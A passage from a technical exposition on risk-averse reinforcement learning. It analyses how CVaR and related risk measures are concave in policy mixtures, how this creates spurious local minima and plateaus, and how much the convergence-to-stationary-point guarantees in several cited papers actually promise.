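For a policy that always plays one arm, the slope towards another arm is the other arm's entry minus the played arm's entry in the row for the played arm's threshold. In the row for A's threshold, B's entry is 0.2 higher than A's, which is the slope found above. Each arm has the lowest entry in the row for its own threshold, so each of the three policies is a strict local minimum.

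There is no limit to how many such arms a problem can have. For any t from 0 to 0.5, let an arm cost 1 with probability 0.2 − 0.4t and t otherwise. A, B and C are the cases t = 0.5, 0 and 0.4. Comparing the formulas for h_t shows that each such arm has the lowest value of h_t at its own threshold, whichever others are available, so a bandit with a hundred of them has at least a hundred local minima.

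### Optimised certainty equivalents

Nothing in the proof of concavity depended on the particular penalty (Z − t)₊/α. It works for every risk measure of the form

ρ(Z) = min over t of { t + E[ℓ(Z − t)] },

where ℓ is a convex penalty with ℓ(0) = 0 and ℓ(x) ≥ x. These are the optimised certainty equivalents. In the reading that Blier-Wong and colleagues give, a decision maker pays t in advance and suffers the penalty ℓ on whatever part of the loss remains. *Markov Decision Processes with Risk-Sensitive Criteria* (2023) describes the corresponding choice for income: consume a certain amount today and keep the uncertain remainder.

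| Penalty ℓ(x) | Risk measure |
|---|---|
| x | the mean |
| x₊/α | CVaR at level α |
| x + κx² | the mean plus κ times the variance |
| (exp(βx) − 1)/β | entropic risk, (1/β) log E[exp(βZ)] |

For each fixed t, the expression in braces is linear in the distribution, so its minimum over t is a concave function of the distribution. The minimum is also convex in the outcomes because ℓ is convex.

Blier-Wong and colleagues also prove a converse, that a risk measure is an optimised certainty equivalent exactly when it satisfies three axioms. The first two are that a more variable loss with the same mean is never less risky, and that the risk of a certain loss is its amount. The third concerns two people with the same risk measure who must take on the losses X and Y, one each, with a fair coin deciding who gets which. Concavity means that the coin toss never lowers the sum of their risks. The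 axiom requires that they can bring the extra risk as close to zero as desired by agreeing beforehand on a payment from the person who gets one loss to the person who gets the other.

If whoever gets arm A receives 0.25 from whoever gets arm B, then A costs 0.25, B costs 1.25 with probability 0.2 and 0.25 otherwise, and both thresholds become 0.25. The payment lowers the CVaR of the coin toss from 0.6 to (0.1 × 1.25 + 0.4 × 0.25)/0.5 = 0.45, which is the average of the two arms' CVaRs. The hump between A and B therefore came entirely from the difference between their thresholds. The hump remains for an agent that only chooses between actions, because it has no one to exchange payments with.

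### Why the worst-case form is not convex in the policy

The worst-case form of CVaR extends to other coherent risk measures, and it seems to promise the opposite result. Kuhn and colleagues credit the general formula to Artzner, Delbaen, Eber and Heath (1999) and Delbaen (2002). After conversion to costs, it reads

ρ(Z) = max over q in 𝒬 of E_q[Z],

where 𝒬 is a set of probability distributions over the outcomes. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* calls this set the risk envelope and states that it is convex and compact. For CVaR the only restriction on q is the familiar cap of 1/α times each outcome's actual probability. A maximum of linear functions is convex, and for fixed probabilities the formula does prove convexity in outcomes. It is tempting to conclude that the objective is a maximum of linear functions of the policy too.

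The conclusion fails because 𝒬 depends on the actual probabilities, and the policy determines those. For arms A and B with α = 0.5, no outcome's weight may exceed twice its probability:

| Policy | Probabilities of costs 1, 0.5, 0 | Upper limits on weights | Worst-case weights | CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | 0, 1, 0 | 0, 2, 0 | 0, 1, 0 | 0.5 |
| Fair coin | 0.1, 0.5, 0.4 | 0.2, 1, 0.8 | 0.2, 0.8, 0 | 0.6 |
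| Always B | 0.2, 0, 0.8 | 0.4, 0, 1.6 | 0.4, 0, 0.6 | 0.4 |

The allowed multipliers depend on the policy. The worst case for the fair coin multiplies the probabilities of the three costs by 2, 1.6 and 0, but applying these multipliers to B gives weights that add up to 0.4 instead of 1, so they are not allowed there. If every policy had the same set of allowed multipliers, each choice from that set would give a linear function, and the maximum of these functions would be convex.

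Comparing the envelopes gives another proof of concavity. The average of the worst-case weights for A and B is (0.2, 0.5, 0.3), which is in the fair coin's envelope and has a mean cost of 0.45. The coin's envelope always contains such averages, so the coin's CVaR can't be lower than the average of the arms' CVaRs. Here the coin's envelope also contains (0.2, 0.8, 0), which is not an average of weights allowed for A and B and raises the coin's CVaR to 0.6.

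### Processes with many states

In a longer process, the same effect combines with the products of probabilities that make the ordinary objective non-convex. Suppose episodes have a fixed length and the agent visits a certain state at most once per episode. If only the action probabilities in that state change, the distribution of the total cost Z is linear in them, so the static CVaR is concave in them. With nested CVaR, the mixing happens again at every step, between the future costs under the different actions.

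In *Long-Run Conditional Value at Risk Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Cao and colleagues (2026) study a different objective. They minimise the CVaR of the cost of a single period after the process has settled into its long-run behaviour. The distribution of that cost is linear in the long-run frequencies of the state-action pairs, the counterpart of the occupancy measure, so CVaR is a concave function of those frequencies. The proof of gradient domination needs an upper bound on the optimality gap, which it gets from the fact that a convex function of the occupancy measure lies above its tangents. Because a concave function lies below its tangents, the same argument gives only a lower bound on the gap.

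For a given threshold t, the problem of Wang and colleagues is an ordinary average-cost problem in which action a in state s costs t + E[(C(s, a) − t)₊]/α, where C(s, a) is the random cost of that period. A policy satisfies what they call the Bellman local optimality equation if its actions are optimal for the costs defined by its own best threshold. The policies "always A", "always B" and "always C" in the bandit all pass the corresponding test, because each has the lowest entry in its own row. A policy can pass this test even if a policy with a different threshold is better.

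Their convergence theorem has the same limitation. Suppose a policy passes the test strictly, meaning that its action in every state is better than all the others. If the algorithm comes close enough to that policy late enough in the run, it converges to that policy, which is locally optimal among randomising policies. The theorem doesn't establish which such policy the algorithm will approach. Wang and colleagues note that Xia and colleagues (2023) have a global algorithm for this objective, but it requires known transition probabilities and cost distributions.

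Concavity does at least simplify the form of the best policy. Çavuş and Ruszczyński prove that for nested CVaR the dynamic programming equations have a solution that never randomises. In *Distributional dynamic risk measures in Markov decision processes*, Cheng and Jaimungal (2022) need only a condition weaker than concavity, that a mixture is never less risky than the less risky of its two components. For static CVaR the best policy need not randomise either, if it can depend on the cost accumulated so far. A search can therefore consider only deterministic policies, but ten states and two actions already give 1,024 of them, even if the policies ignore accumulated cost, and many could be local minima.

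### Variance, spectral measures and value-at-risk

The variance of a mixture has an exact formula. If a coin selects a cost with mean m₁ and variance v₁ with probability w, and otherwise one with mean m₂ and variance v₂, the variance is

wv₁ + (1 − w)v₂ + w(1 − w)(m₁ − m₂)².

The last term is the extra risk from the coin toss, and it is zero only when the means are equal. Blier-Wong and colleagues prove that the mean–variance criterion is the only optimised certainty equivalent that is linear in every mixture of costs with equal means.

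If a policy chooses arm B with probability θ and arm A otherwise, its mean cost plus κ times the variance is 0.5 − 0.3θ + κ(0.25θ − 0.09θ²). When κ is between 1.2 and 1.875, B has the lower objective, but A is a local minimum. At κ = 1.5, for example, the objective is 0.5 for A and 0.44 for B, yet gradient descent ends at A from any θ below about 0.28. A softmax policy with equal initial scores starts at θ = 0.5, so it would avoid this local minimum, though not the one under CVaR.

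Variance is also flawed because it is not monotone, as *Dynamic Programming for Epistemic Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes* points out. Adding the mean doesn't always fix this. With κ = 3, a cost that is 0 or 1 with equal probability scores 0.5 + 3 × 0.25 = 1.25, while a certain cost of 1 scores only 1. Minimizing this criterion therefore selects the certain cost of 1, even though the alternative never costs more and costs nothing half the time.

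A spectral risk measure is a weighted average of CVaRs at different levels, with heavier weights on worse outcomes. Shapiro and Li (2026), in *Statistical robustness and time consistency in risk averse optimization*, observe that all coherent spectral measures are concave in the distribution, since each CVaR is. The mean is the CVaR at α = 1 and is linear in the distribution, so giving it some weight makes the objective less concave. If the objective for arms A and B is w times the mean plus 1 − w times the CVaR, its slope at A is 0.2 − 0.5w, and A is no longer a local minimum once w exceeds 0.4. However, the agent is then minimising a less risk-averse objective.

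Shapiro and Li focus mainly on a statistical consequence of concavity. Suppose a sure loss of K replaces a small fraction ε of a distribution. For a concave measure that satisfies the first three conditions for coherence, the new risk is at least (1 − ε) times the old risk, plus εK. However small ε is, a large enough K can raise the risk by any amount. This sensitivity is useful to someone worried about rare disasters, but it makes the measure hard to estimate from data with outliers. It also affects exploration, because a policy that tries a new action with a small probability ε changes its cost distribution in this way. Under CVaR, each cost above the threshold then adds its excess multiplied by ε/α, while costs below the threshold contribute nothing, however low they are.

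Measures such as value-at-risk, the threshold where the worst fraction α of outcomes begins, have been suggested for when statistical robustness matters. Value-at-risk is less sensitive to outliers, but it is even less suited to gradient descent. For arms A and B, it is 0.5 while θ is below 0.625 and 0 afterwards. The slope at θ = 0.5 is zero, so gradient descent that starts there never moves.

### The entropic exception

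Entropic risk is concave in mixtures like every other optimised certainty equivalent, yet mixing alone creates no false optimum. The reason is that

(1/β) log E[exp(βZ)]

is an increasing function of E[exp(βZ)], which is linear in the distribution. Between two arms the objective therefore always moves in one direction. With β = 2, A scores 0.5, B scores 0.412, and a fair coin scores 0.458. The coin is slightly above the average of the two, 0.456, as concavity requires, but there is no hump, and gradient descent reaches B from every θ above zero. In a longer process, the products of probabilities remain, along with any stationary points they cause.

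Cheng and Jaimungal also prove that entropic risk is concave, but remark that it promotes randomised actions. For costs, this remark is wrong. It contradicts their own condition for deterministic policies, and choosing between two arms with a fair coin never does better than always choosing the better arm.

Blier-Wong and colleagues' axiom of fair-coin independence requires that if one cost is less risky than another, it stays less risky after a fair coin mixes each with the same third cost. CVaR violates this axiom in the bandit. B is less risky than A, with a CVaR of 0.4 against 0.5, but mixing B with A raises its CVaR to 0.6, while mixing A with itself leaves it at 0.5. Among the monotone optimised certainty equivalents, only entropic risk and the mean, which is its limit as β approaches zero, satisfy the axiom. Of these, only the mean is coherent, because doubling a cost does not generally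 double its entropic risk. Avoiding such reversals within this family therefore requires giving up either coherence or risk aversion.

### Risk measures that reward randomising

Some coherent measures are not concave in mixtures. According to Shapiro and Li, every coherent measure that depends only on the distribution of the cost is a maximum of spectral measures, provided the probability space has no atoms. Spectral measures are concave in mixtures, but a maximum of concave functions need not be. Cheng and Jaimungal give an example in which the risk is the larger of two spectral measures. The first is 0.8 times the mean plus 0.2 times the CVaR at level 0.1, and the second is the CVaR at level 0.5. One action costs 5 with probability 0.1 and nothing otherwise, and another costs 1.4 with probability 0.5 and nothing otherwise. Each action has a risk of 1.4, but choosing between them with a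 fair coin has a risk of 1.2. The best mixture chooses the second action with probability 5/12 and has a risk of about 1.17.

They explain this as a game in which an opponent sees the policy's probabilities, but not the resulting action, and picks whichever of the two measures is worse for the agent. Each action is bad under only one of them, so randomising protects the agent against both.

Çavuş and Ruszczyński found the same effect in a medical decision, with invented transition probabilities. Each month, a patient can wait, with a 0.118% chance of dying, or have an organ transplant, with a 9.218% chance of dying. They apply the mean–semideviation risk measure, E[Z] + κE[(Z − E[Z])₊], in nested form to the negative of the months of life. With κ = 0, the measure is the ordinary mean, and waiting is best. With κ = 1, an immediate transplant is the best deterministic policy, but a randomised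 policy that chooses a transplant with probability 0.0127 each month is better. By their figures, the randomised policy is worth about 428 months of certain life, compared with 425 for an immediate transplant and 424 for waiting indefinitely. They interpret this as a long and random wait diluting the risk of the operation.

Mean–semideviation fits the description of a maximum of spectral measures, because the semideviation equals the largest value of α(CVaRα(Z) − E[Z]) over all levels α. But losing concavity does not make the objective convex. For arms A and B with κ = 1 it equals

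0.5 + 0.1θ − 0.24θ².

B scores 0.36, lower than A's 0.5, but the slope at A is positive, and gradient descent from any θ below about 0.21 ends at A.

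## What does "converges to an ε-stationary point" mean?

A search that reaches an ε-stationary point has found a policy where small changes to its parameters barely improve the objective. For a smooth objective without constraints, this means the norm of the gradient is at most ε. Convergence theorems for risk-averse policies rarely guarantee more, because such objectives can have many local minima. The guarantee does not limit how much better other policies can be. It usually covers only one of the policies the search visits, often without identifying which one. How strict a given ε is also depends on how the policy is parameterized.

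### Counting the steps

A function f is L-smooth if its gradient changes by at most L times the distance moved:

‖∇f(θ) − ∇f(θ′)‖ ≤ L‖θ − θ′‖.

Take a gradient step of size 1/L, from θₖ to θₖ₊₁ = θₖ − ∇f(θₖ)/L. If the slope stayed constant along the way, f would fall by ‖∇f(θₖ)‖²/L. The slope can change, but smoothness means that this costs at most half of the fall, so

f(θₖ₊₁) ≤ f(θₖ) − ‖∇f(θₖ)‖²/(2L).

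This is the descent inequality. Over T steps, the total fall cannot exceed Δ, the starting value minus the lowest possible value. The squared gradient norms therefore add up to at most 2LΔ, and the smallest of them is no larger than their average:

min over k < T of ‖∇f(θₖ)‖² ≤ 2LΔ/T.

Reaching a gradient norm of ε thus takes at most 2LΔ/ε² steps. With L = 10, Δ = 1 and ε = 0.01, that is 200,000 steps. Each step from a point with a gradient norm above 0.01 lowers the objective by more than 0.000005. The objective can fall by at most 1, so there can be fewer than 200,000 such steps.

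The argument uses the best policy only in Δ, as a lower bound on the objective. A run that ends in the worst local minimum satisfies the theorem as well as one that finds the optimum. *Lower Bounds for Finding Stationary Points I* (2017) contrasts this with convex optimisation, where the usual question is how long it takes to bring the objective within ε of its minimum. In the convex case ε is measured in units of cost, while for a stationary point it is measured in cost per unit of change in the parameters.

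### Noisy gradients

An agent that learns from experience has to estimate the gradient from sampled episodes. Suppose each estimate is correct on average and has variance at most σ². For a step size η of at most 1/L, the descent inequality becomes

E[f(θₖ₊₁)] ≤ E[f(θₖ)] − (η/2) E‖∇f(θₖ)‖² + Lη²σ²/2,

and the average squared gradient norm over T steps is at most 2Δ/(ηT) + Lησ². Small steps reduce the effect of the noise but slow the descent. The best compromise needs

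T = 8LΔσ²/ε⁴

steps to bring the average down to ε². With the same numbers and σ = 1, this is 8 billion steps instead of 200,000, and halving ε multiplies it by 16.

Ghadimi and Lan (2013), in *Stochastic First- and Zeroth-order Methods for Nonconvex Stochastic Programming*, introduced a randomised stochastic gradient method for this setting and showed that it needs at most on the order of 1/ε⁴ gradient estimates. Arjevani, Foster and colleagues (2019), in *Lower Bounds for Non-Convex Stochastic Optimization*, prove that for any algorithm that uses only unbiased gradient estimates of bounded variance, some smooth function requires at least that order of estimates. If the estimates also vary smoothly with the parameters, in a mean-squared sense, the lower bound drops to order 1/ε³, which variance-reduction methods attain. These bounds describe the hardest functions in a large class, so a particular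 decision problem may be much easier.

### Which policy the guarantee covers

The inequality for exact gradients applies to whichever of the T policies has the smallest gradient, which need not be the one with the lowest cost. With noisy gradients, the agent can't observe which policy has the smallest gradient. The usual solution is to pick one of the T policies uniformly at random. Its expected squared gradient norm equals the average over the run, so the bound applies to it.

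Practitioners normally keep the last policy, which this argument doesn't cover. The bound for the randomly chosen policy also holds only in expectation. If the expected squared gradient norm is at most ε², Markov's inequality only limits the chance that the norm is 10ε or more to 1%. Repeating the run and estimating the gradient at several candidates reduces that chance but requires more episodes.

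### How the parameters change the meaning of ε

Suppose two arms have costs that differ by 1, and a softmax policy chooses the worse arm 99.9% of the time. The derivative of the expected cost with respect to either score has size 0.999 × 0.001, or about 0.001, so the gradient norm is about 0.0014. The policy is ε-stationary for ε = 0.01, although its expected cost is 0.999 above the best. In the direct parameterisation, the same policy has a first-order gap of 0.999, so it fails the test for ε = 0.01.

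The units of the scores matter too. If a program stores each score multiplied by 100, the gradient at every policy becomes 100 times smaller and L becomes 10,000 times smaller. Gradient descent with step size 1/L still visits the same policies. But for a given ε, the bound 2LΔ/ε² is 10,000 times smaller, because the condition on the policy is 100 times weaker. A rate such as 1/ε⁴ is therefore little guide to the quality of a policy unless the parameters and the constants are known.

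### Policies on the boundary

With constraints, the plain gradient norm is the wrong measure of stationarity. In the earlier example of two decisions in sequence, the objective was −xy, with probabilities x and y between 0 and 1, and gradient descent went from (0.001, 0.001) to the optimum at (1, 1). The gradient norm is 0.0014 at the start and stays below 0.01 for the first 20 steps, while the policy still fails more than 99.99% of the time. At the optimum it is 1.41, because the objective would keep falling if x and y could exceed 1. Choosing the policy with the smallest gradient norm would therefore return the starting point.

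The first-order gap G, the largest value of ∇f(x)·(x − y) over all allowed points y, corrects one of these errors. It is zero at (1, 1). At the starting point it is about 0.002, so that policy still counts as ε-stationary for ε = 0.01. G is also called the Frank–Wolfe gap, after an algorithm that moves part of the way towards the y that attains the maximum. If R is the diameter of the allowed set, moving a fraction s of the way changes f by at most −sG + s²LR²/2. If the best s is no greater than 1, it lowers f by at least G²/(2LR²), and the same counting argument gives a number of steps of order 1/ε².

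Other theorems bound the length of a projected gradient step divided by the step size η, which is also zero at constrained stationary points. The gap G is at most R + η‖∇f‖ times this quantity, so a bound on it gives a bound on G.

### Objectives with kinks

Smoothness fails for a function such as |θ|, whose slope is 1 or −1 everywhere except at its minimum. A point one millionth away from the minimum has the same slope as a point far away, so a small slope can't serve as a sign of progress. The standard substitute is the Moreau envelope,

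f_δ(x) = min over w of { f(w) + ‖w − x‖²/(2δ) }.

Let w* be the point that attains the minimum in the envelope's definition. The gradient of the envelope at x is (x − w*)/δ. If its norm is at most ε, then w* lies within δε of x, and f is no higher at w* than at x and has a generalised slope of at most ε there. For |θ| with δ = 0.1, the point θ = 0.001 has w* = 0 and an envelope gradient of 0.01. The small gradient guarantees that a nearly stationary point is nearby, in this case the true minimum, but the slope at θ itself is still 1.

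The method needs a weakly convex function, meaning one that becomes convex when the quadratic (ℓ/2)‖x‖² is added, and δ must be smaller than 1/ℓ. A robust objective is weakly convex if the cost under each model is ℓ-smooth in the policy's parameters, because adding the quadratic makes each cost convex and a maximum of convex functions is convex.

CVaR is a minimum over thresholds t, so its kinks point upward. In the earlier bandit, arm A always costs 0.5 and arm B costs 1 with probability 0.2. If θ is the probability of choosing B, CVaR at α = 0.5 has a sharp peak at θ = 0.625. Adding a quadratic, however steep, does not make the function convex there.

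Authors therefore often treat t as an additional variable and minimise

F(θ, t) = t + E_θ[(Z − t)₊]/α

over the policy and the threshold together. The lowest value of F is the lowest CVaR, so the reformulation doesn't change the best policy. With finitely many possible costs z, each term p_θ(z)(z − t)₊ is the larger of p_θ(z)(z − t) and 0. If the probabilities depend smoothly on the policy's parameters, F is thus a sum of maxima of smooth functions, and it is weakly convex on any bounded range of t.

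The joint problem keeps the bad local minima. For the two arms and t between 0 and 0.5,

F(θ, t) = 1 − t − 0.6θ + 1.6θt.

"Always A" with t = 0.5 has the value 0.5 and remains a local minimum, while "always B" with t = 0 has the value 0.4. The peak of the CVaR has become a saddle point at θ = 0.625 and t = 0.375, where both partial derivatives are zero. Raising θ by 0.1 while lowering t by 0.1 reduces F from 0.625 to 0.609, but raising both by 0.1 increases it to 0.641.

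### Theorems for distortion and other smooth risk measures

Early convergence results for risk-averse policy gradients were mostly asymptotic, meaning they describe the limit of an endless run and give no bound for a finite one. Chow and Ghavamzadeh (2014) developed policy gradient methods for the CVaR of the total cost, and Tamar and colleagues (2015) developed them for coherent risk measures in general. Vijayan and Prashanth (2023), in *A policy gradient approach for optimization of smooth risk measures*, describe asymptotic results as typical of the field. They name one exception, a bound by Prashanth and Fu under which the squared gradient shrinks as 1/N^(1/3) after N updates.

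In *Policy Gradient Methods for Distortion Risk Measures*, Vijayan and Prashanth (2021) improve this to 1/√N for distortion risk measures. For a non-negative cost, such a measure is

ρ(Z) = ∫ g(P(Z > x)) dx,

where g increases from g(0) = 0 to g(1) = 1. With g(s) = s it is the mean. A concave g inflates the probabilities of high costs and makes the measure risk-averse. (Applied to rewards that the agent maximises, as in the paper, the same g would make the agent seek risk, but the convergence proof works for both.) The dual-power function g(s) = 1 − (1 − s)², for example, gives the expected cost of the worse of two independent episodes.

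The algorithm runs a batch of episodes, sorts them by total cost, and weights each one by rank. With the dual-power function, the weights rise from nearly 0 for the lowest-cost episode to 2 for the highest-cost one. The gradient estimate is biased because the algorithm applies g′ to an estimated distribution, but its mean squared error shrinks in inverse proportion to the batch size. After N updates with √N episodes each, the algorithm returns one of the N policies at random.

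The theorem assumes that the first two derivatives of log π and of g are bounded. CVaR corresponds to g(s) = min(s/α, 1), which has a kink at s = α, so the theorem doesn't cover it. The proof also needs a maximum episode length. Vijayan and Prashanth infer one from a finite average length, but this doesn't follow, because a quantity such as the number of coin tosses before the first head can have a finite average and no maximum. The result therefore applies to problems that cut episodes off at a fixed length.

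The constants can be large. For the dual-power function, their formula for the smoothness constant gives L of about 8 million when total rewards are between −100 and 100, episodes have at most 100 steps, and derivatives of log π are bounded by 1.

Vijayan and Prashanth define a point as ε-stationary if the expected *squared* norm of the gradient is at most ε, and reaching one takes on the order of 1/ε² updates. Reducing the gradient norm itself to ε takes on the order of 1/ε⁴ updates. Each of the N updates uses √N episodes, so this stricter target takes on the order of 1/ε⁶ episodes in total, or 10¹² for ε = 0.01, ignoring constant factors.

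Their 2023 paper covers any risk measure that is smooth in the policy's parameters, including mean–variance. The algorithm estimates the gradient without a formula by shifting the parameters slightly in a random direction and in the opposite direction, running a batch of episodes for each, and comparing the two estimated risks. The squared gradient again shrinks as 1/√N, but this flexibility raises the number of episodes per update to about 2N, so reaching a gradient norm of ε takes order 1/ε⁸ episodes in total. A second version reuses episodes from a separate policy and needs far fewer. They leave CVaR for future work and suggest a smooth approximation to its distortion function.

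Smoothness doesn't remove bad local minima. For arms A and B, the dual-power measure is

0.5 + 0.2θ − 0.34θ².

The objective is 0.5 for A and 0.36 for B, and it peaks at θ ≈ 0.29. Gradient descent from any lower θ moves towards A, and the convergence theorem also holds for that run.

*Stochastic Approximation Methods for Distortion Risk Measure Optimization* (2025) proves convergence to the optimum itself, but it assumes that the objective has only one stationary point and that this point is the optimum. The two-arm example violates this assumption, and checking whether a real problem satisfies it may be as hard as finding the best policy.

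### Exponential utility

*Towards Efficient Risk-Sensitive Policy Gradient* (Liu, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) studies exponential utility. Converted to costs, the objective is (1/β)E[exp(βZ)] with β > 0, which ranks policies in the same order as entropic risk. The paper's theorem bounds the smallest expected gradient norm over the run but doesn't identify the update at which it occurs. The paper reports that this takes on the order of 1/ε² updates, but its formula gives that order only for exact gradients. With noisy estimates, the formula gives 1/ε⁴, the same order as for ordinary costs.

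They also argue that risk aversion can make convergence faster. The argument requires a β for which eʸ < y, where y is β times the sum of the absolute discounted rewards, but no such β exists. The paper gets its range of β from an algebraic slip, which gives the smallest value of eʸ/y as β²e instead of e, or about 2.72. With the correct value, the same reasoning shows that the risk-averse objective has the larger smoothness constant, so the upper bound on the number of updates increases.

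Their gradient formula also wrongly drops the rewards earned before each action. Dropping them is valid when the objective is an expected sum, because the earlier rewards cancel on average. In the exponential of a sum, the earlier rewards multiply everything that follows, so they do not cancel.

In their CartPole experiments, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, moderate risk aversion (β = 0.1) gave faster convergence and higher returns than the ordinary objective over ten runs. The theory doesn't explain this result. In a grid world, the gradient norm also fell faster with β = 0.1 and β = 0.5, but gradient norms of different objectives are hard to compare. For example, adding 10 to the cost of every episode doesn't change the ranking of policies, but with β = 0.5 it multiplies the gradient of the exponential utility by e⁵, or about 148.

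### Risk over models and risk in constraints

Wang, Lin and Zhou (2025), in *Bayesian Risk-Sensitive Policy Optimization For MDPs With General Loss Functions*, apply a coherent risk measure to uncertainty about the model. They use the data to compute a probability distribution over transition models, then minimise the risk of the loss across those models. For a fixed dataset, they show that the expected gradient norm is of order 1/√T + 1/√r after T updates with r sampled models each. Reaching a norm of ε therefore takes order 1/ε⁴ sampled models in total. Sampling them requires no new experience, because they are drawn from the computed distribution. One detail of the theorem is doubtful, because it bounds the plain gradient norm even though each update is projected back onto a bounded set, and that norm need not be small at a solution on the boundary.

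They state that only stationarity is achievable for a fixed dataset. As data accumulate, the distribution concentrates on the true model, the risk measure has less effect, and a global guarantee holds under further assumptions. In a small navigation problem with only five data points, the most risk-averse version of their method had an average loss of 32.85 under the true model, compared with 32.50 for the best policy and 37.06 for a method that treated the estimated model as correct. A method guaranteed only to reach a stationary point can therefore still find a policy very close to the optimum.

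Lee, Pougkakiotis and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents*, allow risk measures in the constraints as well as in the objective. They apply these measures to the cost of a single step, weighted by how often the policy incurs it, rather than to the total cost of an episode. Each risk measure has a threshold t, and each constraint has a multiplier, which sets the penalty for violating it. When the thresholds and multipliers are fixed, finding the policy is an ordinary average-cost problem. The algorithm alternates between solving that problem with a standard solver and adjusting the thresholds and multipliers by gradient steps.

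Their theorem bounds the gradient of a Moreau envelope in the thresholds alone. It assumes that the solver returns a nearly optimal policy every time, with errors that change the gradients by at most order ε². Even then, the bound on the number of rounds is of order 1/ε⁶, or 1/ε⁸ with noisy estimates. For ε = 0.01, the bound with noisy estimates is 10¹⁶ calls to the solver, ignoring constants. The experiments used between 5 and 18 million training steps.

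A perfect solver would not remove the bad local minimum in the two-arm problem. For each t, it would choose the arm with the lower value of F, which leaves a function of t alone:

| Threshold t | Best arm | Value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | B | 0.4 |
| 0.375 | A and B tie | 0.625 |
| 0.5 | A | 0.5 |

The function is linear between these thresholds. A search that starts at t = 0.45 moves to t = 0.5 and returns "always A". The peak at the tie also violates the theorem's smoothness assumption. Lee and colleagues suggest adding a little random noise to enforce smoothness, but this would only round off the peak between the two minima.

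In their simulated navigation tasks, the trained agents violated no constraints. In the task called Button, an unconstrained agent had a violation cost of 151 and a reward of 24.3, while theirs had a cost of zero and a reward of 2.6. We can't tell from the theorem whether a safe policy with a much higher reward exists.

### Second-order guarantees

A point with a small gradient may be a saddle point or a local maximum. Second-order stationarity also requires the smallest eigenvalue of the Hessian to be at least −√(Mε), where M bounds how fast the Hessian changes. At the saddle in the joint CVaR problem, the smallest eigenvalue is −1.6, so that point fails this condition when ε is small.

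*Policy Newton Methods for Distortion Riskmetrics* (Pachal, Maniyar and Prashanth, 2026) proves the first guarantee of this kind for a risk-sensitive objective. The algorithm estimates the gradient and the Hessian from sampled episodes. Each update minimises a quadratic approximation of the objective plus a penalty proportional to the cube of the step length. At a saddle point the gradient is zero, so it gives no direction to move in, but the quadratic approximation still decreases along a direction of negative curvature. The cubic penalty limits the length of the step.

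The method needs order 1/ε^3.5 episodes, compared with 1/ε⁶ on the same scale for the 2021 method of Vijayan and Prashanth. Pachal and colleagues list the older figure as 1/ε², which makes the new method look slower because the 1/ε² figure uses the squared-gradient definition. The table below converts all the results to a gradient norm of ε with noisy estimates, ignoring constants, but the results are still in different units.

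| Source | Where the risk measure applies | Order of the total cost |
|---|---|---|
| Vijayan and Prashanth (2021) | Total cost, smooth distortion measures | 1/ε⁶ episodes |
| Vijayan and Prashanth (2023) | Total cost, any smooth measure | 1/ε⁸ episodes |
| Liu and colleagues | Total cost, exponential utility | 1/ε⁴ episodes |
| Wang, Lin and Zhou | Uncertainty about the model | 1/ε⁴ sampled models |
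| Lee and colleagues | Cost of a single step | 1/ε⁸ calls to a policy solver |
| Pachal and colleagues | Total cost, with a curvature condition | 1/ε^3.5 episodes |

The second-order theorem requires three bounded derivatives of the distortion function, so it also excludes CVaR. It again covers a randomly chosen policy and bounds the *expected* curvature, so strong positive curvature at some policies could offset negative curvature at others. In the experiments, the distortion functions gave extra weight to high rewards, so the agents sought risk. On a grid beside a cliff, they took the shorter path along the edge and occasionally fell off. These runs test the optimiser, but not its usefulness for cautious policies.

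No condition on the gradient and curvature at a single point can exclude a bad local minimum, because both can be the same there as at a good one. The dual-power measure for arms A and B satisfies all the assumptions about the distortion function. If a softmax policy chooses B with probability 0.001, the slope and curvature with respect to the difference in scores are both about 0.0002. The policy therefore passes the second-order test for ε = 0.001, although its risk is 0.14 above that of always choosing B.

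Escaping from such a point requires comparing the current policy with distant ones. Wang and colleagues, whose algorithm minimises long-run CVaR, show why in their proof of local optimality. They write the difference in CVaR between a new policy and the current one as the new policy's extra cost at the current threshold minus its gain from switching to its own best threshold. For nearby policies, the extra cost grows at least in proportion to the distance, while the gain grows at most with the square of the distance, so the current policy is better. Further away, the gain can exceed the extra cost. In the two-arm problem, the extra cost of moving all the way from A to B is 0.2 and the gain is 0.3, so the CVaR falls by 0.1.

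## How bad can a stationary risk-averse policy be?

A stationary policy can have the worst possible CVaR while another policy has the best possible one. CVaR is often constant over a large region of policies, and gradient descent that starts inside such a region never moves. Practical methods for static CVaR also encounter these flat regions. Several remedies make training more reliable, but none has been proven to reach the best policy. For nested risk, the optimality gap has a bound, but two terms in that bound do not shrink however long the search runs.

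### A plateau over most policies

Huang and colleagues start their analysis of nested risk with a bandit. Arm 1 has a cost of 1 with probability 0.8 and 0 otherwise, and arm 2 always has a cost of 0.5. Arm 2 has the lower average cost and the lower CVaR at every α. If the agent plays arm 1 with probability θ, the cost is 1 with probability 0.8θ.

At α = 0.1, once 0.8θ reaches 0.1, costs of 1 fill the whole worst tenth of outcomes and CVaR equals 1, the highest value it can take. This happens at θ = 0.125. Below that point some costs of 0.5 enter the tail, and

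CVaR = [0.8θ + 0.5(0.1 − 0.8θ)]/0.1 = 0.5 + 4θ.

The gradient is therefore zero for every θ above 0.125, which is seven eighths of all policies. A softmax policy with equal scores starts at θ = 0.5, where arm 1's bad outcome occurs 40% of the time. Playing arm 1 a little less often lowers that figure, but the worst tenth of outcomes still consists entirely of costs of 1.

The plateau grows as α shrinks, and the slope beside it gets steeper:

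| α | CVaR equals 1 when θ is at least | Slope below that point |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.625 | 0.8 |
| 0.25 | 0.3125 | 1.6 |
| 0.1 | 0.125 | 4 |
| 0.01 | 0.0125 | 40 |

The average cost, 0.5 + 0.3θ, has the same positive slope everywhere, so ordinary gradient descent finds arm 2 from any starting point. CVaR never falls as θ rises, so it has no hump like the one that separated arms A and B. Every policy in the interior of the plateau is stationary, though Huang and colleagues describe θ = 0 and θ = 1 as the two stationary points. A search that starts in the interior of the plateau therefore stays where it started.

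The gap between the plateau and the best policy is 0.5. If arm 2 had zero cost, the plateau would cover the same policies and the gap would be 1, the full range of possible costs. As with arms A and B, spreading the starting states cannot help. A richer policy class cannot help either, because this one already contains every policy and so satisfies Bhandari and Russo's closure condition.

### A bound with two residuals

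For direct policies, Huang and colleagues prove a weaker version of gradient domination:

optimality gap ≤ C · (G(π) + ε_L + ε_U).

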